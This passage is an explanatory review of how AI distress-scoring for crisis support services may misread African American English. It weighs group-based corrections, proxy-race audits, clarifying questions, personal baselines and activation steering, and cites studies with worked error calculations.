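Either could happen with AAE. Wrongly detecting anger would raise the score if the service counts anger as distress, and missing sadness would lower it. The same writer's score could be three points too high after a joke containing a swear word and only one point too high after a quiet, sad message.

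### Audits that guess the group

Guessing users' groups can also distort a check for bias when the guess and the outcome depend on the same thing. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Fairness Under Unawareness* with a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich area *a* and everyone in the poor area *b*, and finds a gap of 100 points. Every mistaken label widens the apparent gap because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan.

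Random mistakes would instead mix the groups and make them look more alike. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the two effects with records of about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They matched each voter with the typical car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. The premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters, based on self-reported race.

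The researchers then guessed race from names and addresses. To isolate the effect of wrong guesses mixing the groups, they gave everyone the average premium for their real racial group and compared people by guessed race. The gap shrank to $1.71, partly because about 22% of the people labelled Black were white. But when they used the actual premiums, the gap grew to $3.42, larger than the gap by real race, because location influenced both the guess and the premium.

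Someone auditing distress scores could make the same mistake. If they guessed race from dialect and compared the average scores of the guessed groups, AAE would influence both the guessed race and the distress score. The measured gap could be larger or smaller than the real gap between Black and white users, depending on whether the system overestimates or underestimates distress in AAE.

### From a score to a decision

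The service's cutoff is 6, so an error changes the decision only if it moves the score across the cutoff. An error of +3 causes a needless call for anyone whose true distress is at least 3 but below 6. An error of −2 causes a missed call for anyone whose true distress is at least 6 but below 8. Someone at 9 still gets a counsellor after an error of −3, but an error of +0.1 changes the decision for someone at 5.9.

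The damage therefore depends on how many people are near the cutoff. In the kidney study, estimates with the race factor were on average only 3.1 points above directly measured function. But of 1,616 Black patients, 462 had estimates that fell below the transplant threshold of 20 during follow-up with the factor, and 589 would have without it. The factor kept the estimates of 127 people, or about 8%, from falling below the threshold during the study.

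Adding a correction c to the reading r has the same effect as moving the cutoff, because r + c ≥ 6 is the same condition as r ≥ 6 − c. If the system adds two points for group B, it calls a counsellor at a reading of 4 instead of 6. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* points out that race-based norms like those in the NFL settlement also amount to a stricter threshold for counting Black people as impaired. A system could also apply a group assumption to the threshold instead of the reading.

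Wong (2026) reports something like this in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, which seems to be the closest published analogue to the whole chain. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same symptoms (a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea) in six languages. The model rated their severity from 1 to 10 and recommended an emergency room (ER), a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

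| Language | Average severity, no location | ER advice, no location | ER advice, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

The advice differed even though the severity scores were nearly the same. Wong attributes this to the model inferring a country from the language and then following that country's customs for seeking care. Two other results support this explanation. Placing the English-speaking patient in Mumbai cut the rate of ER advice from 30% to zero, and translating the Japanese prompt into English raised it from zero to 37%, so the model had apparently understood the Japanese.

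An inferred country can't be the whole explanation, though. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating the location in the prompt should have removed its effect. Yet for patients in the United States, the share of responses advising an ER visit still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Perhaps mentioning a country that doesn't match the language makes the model give more weight to location. The study also covers only one model and one set of physical symptoms, and a country's customs for seeking care are a different kind of norm from a race's supposed habits of expressing distress. Still, the model gave very different advice despite nearly equal severity scores, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed the difference.

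### What averages hide

A summary figure such as accuracy gives the share of ratings that are correct, but not whether the wrong ones are too high or too low. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts in Chinese produced lower ratings of depression than prompts in English at every level of severity, a pattern that accuracy alone would not show.

A system whose errors average zero can still make many wrong decisions. Suppose it accurately reads the distress of all 100 members of group B and assigns them all to the right group. Half have a true distress of 7 and need a counsellor, and half have a true distress of 5 and don't.

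| Members | True distress | Underreport by | Estimate after + 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 2 | 7 | Counsellor, needed |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | 5 | No counsellor, needed |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 5 | No counsellor, not needed |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 7 | Counsellor, not needed |

The norm and the average estimate are both right, and the service calls the right number of counsellors, 50. But it makes the wrong decision for 40 people, missing 20 who need help and calling a counsellor for 20 who don't.

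GPT-5's ratings in the study by Aquilina and colleagues had a similar balance. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model rated 18.6% of posts too high and 19.6% too low. Some of this balance came from the three-level scale, because any error on the calmest posts had to be too high and any error on the most distressed posts had to be too low. But among the posts the community considered moderate or worse, the model rated 39% too low. A service that called a counsellor only for posts the model rated moderate or worse would have missed all of those writers.

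## Whether to correct, and what to use instead of a guessed group

A support service that has guessed a writer's group can ignore the guess, correct for the likeliest group, or scale the correction to the probability that the writer belongs to that group. It can also avoid using groups by asking the writer or comparing the message with the writer's earlier ones.

| Choice | What it can repair | What it leaves |
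|---|---|---|
| No group correction | Nothing, though it adds no new error | Underreporting and misread dialect |
| Correct for the likeliest group | The group's average underreporting, if the guess is right | Wrong guesses, within-group variation, misread dialect |
| Weight by probability | The same, with less damage from wrong guesses | Within-group variation, misread dialect |
| Ask the writer | Missing details, misread grammar, some underreporting | Whatever the writer won't say or hasn't recognised |
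| Compare with earlier messages | Habits and misreadings that stay constant | Long-standing distress, and anyone without a history |

### What a 54.5% guess is worth

A user flagged by the fairly good detector in the earlier example has a 54.5% chance of being a member of the group. Suppose that members understate their distress by exactly two points and everyone else reports it fully. If *p* is the probability of membership and the system adds *c* points, the expected squared error is

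p(2 − c)² + (1 − p)c².

This is smallest when c = 2p, which here means adding 1.09 points.

| Rule | Points added | Error for a member | Error for a non-member | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Likeliest group | 2 | 0 | +2 | 1.8 |
| Weighted by probability | 1.09 | −0.91 | +1.09 | 1.0 |

Correcting for the likeliest group is barely better than doing nothing. Weighting cuts the squared error by more than half, but it gives nobody the right score. It also does worse than correcting for the likeliest group when judged by the average size of the error rather than its square (0.99 points against 0.91).

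The table assumes that the two-point norm is right. If the true difference between the groups is *D*, adding *c* points beats doing nothing only when *c* is less than 2pD. The full two-point correction therefore helps only if the true difference is above about 1.8 points, and a norm that is 10% too high removes the gain. The weighted correction has a lower threshold of one point, but the depression questionnaires don't show that the difference for Black Americans is above it.

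Weighting also works badly with a cutoff. A flagged writer whose reading is at least 4 but below 6 needs a counsellor if they are a member and not otherwise, so the chance that they need one is 54.5% across that range. Yet the weighted score reaches 6 only for readings of about 4.9 or more, so the service would call a counsellor at 5 but not at 4.5. It would do better to decide how many needless calls it will accept to avoid one missed call. If a missed call is twice as bad as a needless one, the service should call whenever the chance of need is above one in three.

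Group members who write in SAE gain almost nothing from weighting. Only 26 of the 809 unflagged users belong to the group, so the weighted correction for an unflagged user is 0.06 points.

### Why information about the person usually helps more

If people within each group also differ in how much they understate their distress, with a standard deviation of two points, the expected squared error rises by 4.0 under every rule, to 6.2, 5.8 and 5.0. Even a perfect detector of the writer's group would leave an error of 4.0, only a fifth less than weighting leaves.

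If the AI instead estimated how much this one writer holds back, with a typical error of one point, it would leave a squared error of 1.0 and would not need to guess the writer's group. Even a poor estimate, with a typical error of 1.9 points, would work slightly better than knowing the group for certain.

A large group difference can coexist with wide variation between individuals. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,074 people who had considered suicide at some point. The odds that a Black participant had told anyone about it were 0.28 times those for a White participant, which is stronger evidence of a difference in reticence than the depression questionnaires provide. But race and seven other demographic characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation in who had told someone.

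The difference may not translate into a fixed number of points either. *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use* suggests that Black and Hispanic adults may not report suicidal thoughts until those thoughts are more severe. If so, adding points to the score of someone who has already reported such thoughts could overcorrect, while someone whose thoughts are not yet severe enough for them to report may write nothing for the system to score.

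Information about the person isn't always better than knowing their group. If the standard deviation within groups were half a point, knowing the group for certain would leave a squared error of only 0.25, and an individual estimate that was typically off by one point would be worse. Group averages are also enough for planning services across a district. And an individual estimate is of little use if the same reticence distorts it.

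### Asking the writer

The simplest approach is to ask about whatever the message left unclear. *AgentMental* (2025), a system for assessing depression, generates follow-up questions when an answer is vague or incomplete. The questions cover a symptom's severity, frequency, duration and impact, and the system stops after a set number. Habitual "be" and stressed BIN express frequency and duration. A model that misunderstood "I be up all night" could ask how many nights a week this happens, and the answer would correct the misreading whatever the writer's race.

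Whether asking also corrects underreporting depends on why the writer held back. Some people leave things out because they don't know what matters. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, one of which they had trained to seek more context. Participants rated that chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But the researchers excluded mental health questions, where people may have stronger reasons to keep quiet.

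Others will answer a direct question about something they have never volunteered. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, 250 people reported suicidal thoughts they had never told anyone about. The survey couldn't count people who also concealed such thoughts from the researchers. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites research in which asking about suicide in clinical settings did not induce suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them.

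Some people still deny suicidal behaviour when asked about it. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* identified 114 hospital visits at which young patients did not report suicidal behaviour that they had reported at another visit. At 40 of these visits, staff assessed the patient anyway because they knew of a psychiatric history. At the other 74, the patient's answer meant that no assessment took place.

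In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), 202 adults with recent mental health problems described using AI for emotional support. Their most common reason was not wanting to burden other people. The more acute their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. If the writer of the invented message expects a frank answer to bring in a counsellor, they may play down their distress when they most need one.

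Recent experiments suggest that models are better at collecting facts than at following up on safety concerns. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-4o and six clinicians interviewed simulated patients who concealed self-harm unless asked directly and carefully, and who played down their substance use at first. GPT-4o recovered 88% of background facts, such as employment and family history, against 39% for the clinicians. But it established the details of the safety concerns it found only 33% of the time, against 67% for the clinicians. It also gave more answers about topics the interview had never raised (57% against 28%), and a model that fills gaps this way might fill them with assumptions about a group.

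The comparison is rough because clinicians completed the form from memory, while GPT-4o had the transcript, and GPT-4o is now an old model. How an interviewer asks questions also matters. Shi and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which patients' disclosure correlated more strongly with open-ended questions (0.72) than with closed ones (0.37).

Questions can also make a chatbot seem more accurate than it is. *PAIR* (2026) tested a conversational agent that estimates its user's emotions. Fourteen participants valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, and the average rating for feeling understood was 5.45 out of 7. These ratings had little relation to how accurate the emotion estimates were.

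Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that feeling understood can make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, and had the assistant ask half of them two questions before it answered. Those participants felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors on topics the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, respect that preference, and still miss the installation deadline.

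If the same happens in conversations about distress, a writer who has just answered a question about sleep may be less likely to object when the chatbot misjudges how bad things are. The chatbot could reduce this risk by stating its interpretation and asking whether it is right, such as "It sounds as if you've been awake most nights and have stopped talking to people about it. Have I got that right?" No published experiment appears to have tested whether such questions reveal hidden distress equally well in AAE and SAE.

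### Comparing people with themselves

A personal baseline is what is usual for one person. To see why it could replace a group correction, take the earlier formula for a reading, r = d − u + m + e, where *d* is true distress, *u* underreporting, *m* dialect misreading and *e* noise. If *u* and *m* are the same in every message, subtracting the person's average reading removes both:

r − average r = (d − average d) + noise.

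The system no longer needs information about the writer's group, or even about how reticent they are, but it has also removed the writer's average distress from its reading.

In the table, everyone understates their distress by two points. The system reads SAE accurately and reads AAE one point too high. The first two people always write in SAE.

| Writer | Usual distress | Distress tonight | Usual reading | Reading tonight | Change |
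|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crisis | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Chronic distress | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm, changes from SAE to AAE | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The baseline flags the first person, whom the service's cutoff of 6 would have missed. It shows nothing unusual for the second, who is just as distressed. For the third, a change of dialect looks like a small change in mood.

Losing stable differences between people is serious because they can make up most of the variation. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), lasting differences between students accounted for 53% to 91% of the variation in weekly health measures, leaving little change within each student to detect. A service should therefore consider a person's usual level as well as any departure from it.

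A more ambitious version learns which words go with distress for each person. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, tested this on 7,680 short texts from 97 adolescents, who rated their emotions when they wrote. One participant felt worse when writing about family, and another when writing about work. A model trained on everyone explained only 6% to 11% of the variation in a typical person's emotions. Separate models for each person explained about as much (6% to 10%), although their predictions were closer to the ratings.

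Most participants had completed dozens of surveys, but a first-time user of a support service has not. The ratings were also self-reported, so a personal model would learn to predict what a reticent writer admits to feeling.

A long chat history doesn't guarantee a strong signal either. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) linked the conversations of 766 people to their scores on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. Their best language model for separating people with at least moderate symptoms from the rest scored 0.591 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About two thirds of the people it flagged were below the threshold, and it missed about half of those above it. The researchers therefore rejected silent screening. They suggested showing pointers to help only when a user discloses an unusual amount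 for them, but didn't test the idea.

Mentioning a user's own baseline may make a chatbot feel more personal without leading users to express more distress. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress management chatbot that referred to changes in users' own data from wearable devices. Users wrote more about their bodies than a comparison group did, but didn't use significantly more words for distress or emotion.

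In the invented message, "I don't tell nobody nothing no more" compares the writer's present with their past. That comparison provides a small baseline, so even a service with no record of this person can detect that something has changed.

### Steering a model to handle AAE better

None of the group corrections fixes a misread dialect. In July 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reported an attempt to change how six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, handle AAE. The researchers gave each model the start of a real AAE tweet and two ways to finish it, one in AAE and one in SAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference for SAE was strongest in sentences with features such as negative concord, which also appears in the invented message.

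To steer a model, the researchers derived a direction from SAE towards AAE, *v*, using 7,000 AAE texts and their SAE translations, much as the film recommendation study derived one from its dialogues. Instead of removing the direction, they added it to the activations, *h*, in four layers:

h′ = h + βwv

Here *β* sets the overall strength and *w* gives more weight to the layers that most affect the preference.

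Steering made models choose the AAE ending for AAE texts more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points. Phi-4's share rose from 39% to 58%. The choices for SAE texts changed by less than three points, so a service might be able to steer every conversation without first guessing who speaks AAE. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and original continuations without knowing which were which. They judged the steered ones a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the originals 10% of the time.

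Choosing a natural ending is different from recognising distress. The researchers' closest test had the models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label 74% of the time before steering and 86% after. Across the six models, 14% to 37% of pairs still received different labels after steering. Matching labels can also both be wrong, as when a model misses the sadness in both versions. Steering might improve the first step of the chain, but nobody appears to have tested it on distress.

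### OpenAI's published policies

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models behave. The October 2025 version of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructs the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That passage concerns misunderstood tasks, not race or distress, but the same principle would favour asking over guessing a person's group.

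OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's aims of recognising signs of distress, calming the conversation, and guiding people towards professional care when appropriate. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Its extra precautions for teenagers on subjects such as self-harm cover users who state at sign-up that they are under 18, so they depend on a stated trait rather than one inferred from how users write.

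The closest thing to a personal history is OpenAI's safety summaries, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, though the company didn't publish the underlying rates. The announcement doesn't mention race, dialect or group norms.

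Safety summaries add earlier warning signs to the present message, whereas a personal baseline subtracts the person's usual level and can hide long-standing distress. But if a model misread an AAE message as threatening and recorded that in a summary, the error could affect later conversations in which the writer used SAE.

OpenAI also lets adult users choose someone it may notify if the user seems to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process using both automated systems and trained reviewers. Reviewers could stop a false alarm caused by dialect, but they probably wouldn't see a message that the automated systems hadn't flagged.

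### How to test the whole chain

Testing the whole chain requires real writers, because invented messages have no true level of distress. Researchers could recruit Black and non-Black people, including AAE and SAE writers in both groups, and ask them to describe their race, class, culture and use of dialect. Each would write about how they had been feeling, as if to a support service.

Clinicians who know AAE would then interview the writers without seeing the messages. The writers would also fill in a questionnaire and rate their mood daily for two weeks. No single measure of distress is fully reliable, so the researchers should report the system's errors against each one. They would also have to arrange human help for anyone at risk, whatever score the system gave.

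Next, people fluent in both dialects would translate each message into the other dialect. They would need to preserve what habitual "be" and stressed BIN convey about frequency and duration. A second AAE version of each message would show how much rewording alone changes the score. This matters because two of the models in the steering study often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet.

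The system would score every version with no correction, with a correction for the guessed group, and with a correction for the group the writer stated. The researchers would record the reading, the guess, the final score and the decision separately.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AAE and SAE versions, no correction | Effect of dialect on the reading |
| Two AAE versions, no correction | Ordinary instability |
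| Guessed-group and stated-group corrections | Effect of wrong guesses |
| Errors with the stated-group correction and with none | Whether the norm helps |
| Decisions under each rule and the decision the measured distress calls for | Missed and needless calls |

One further calculation shows whether the correction depends on how a person happens to write:

(AAE score with correction − AAE score without) − (SAE score with correction − SAE score without).

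The same person wrote both versions, so the result should be zero. If the system adds two points to the AAE version and none to the SAE version, the result is two.

This works for a formal correction, which the researchers can turn off. To detect an informal one, they would have to add the three changes to the message described earlier. They could test the alternatives on the same people by asking follow-up questions and collecting messages over several months. A personal baseline should also have to predict better than simply assuming that each person will feel as they usually do. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* applies this standard to phone and watch data.

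Researchers would need about 96 distressed people per group to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share the system misses. Sehgal and colleagues had 71 Black participants, of whom only 12 had at least moderate symptoms. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 570 Black participants to find 96, and more if they wanted separate figures for people who write in AAE and in SAE.
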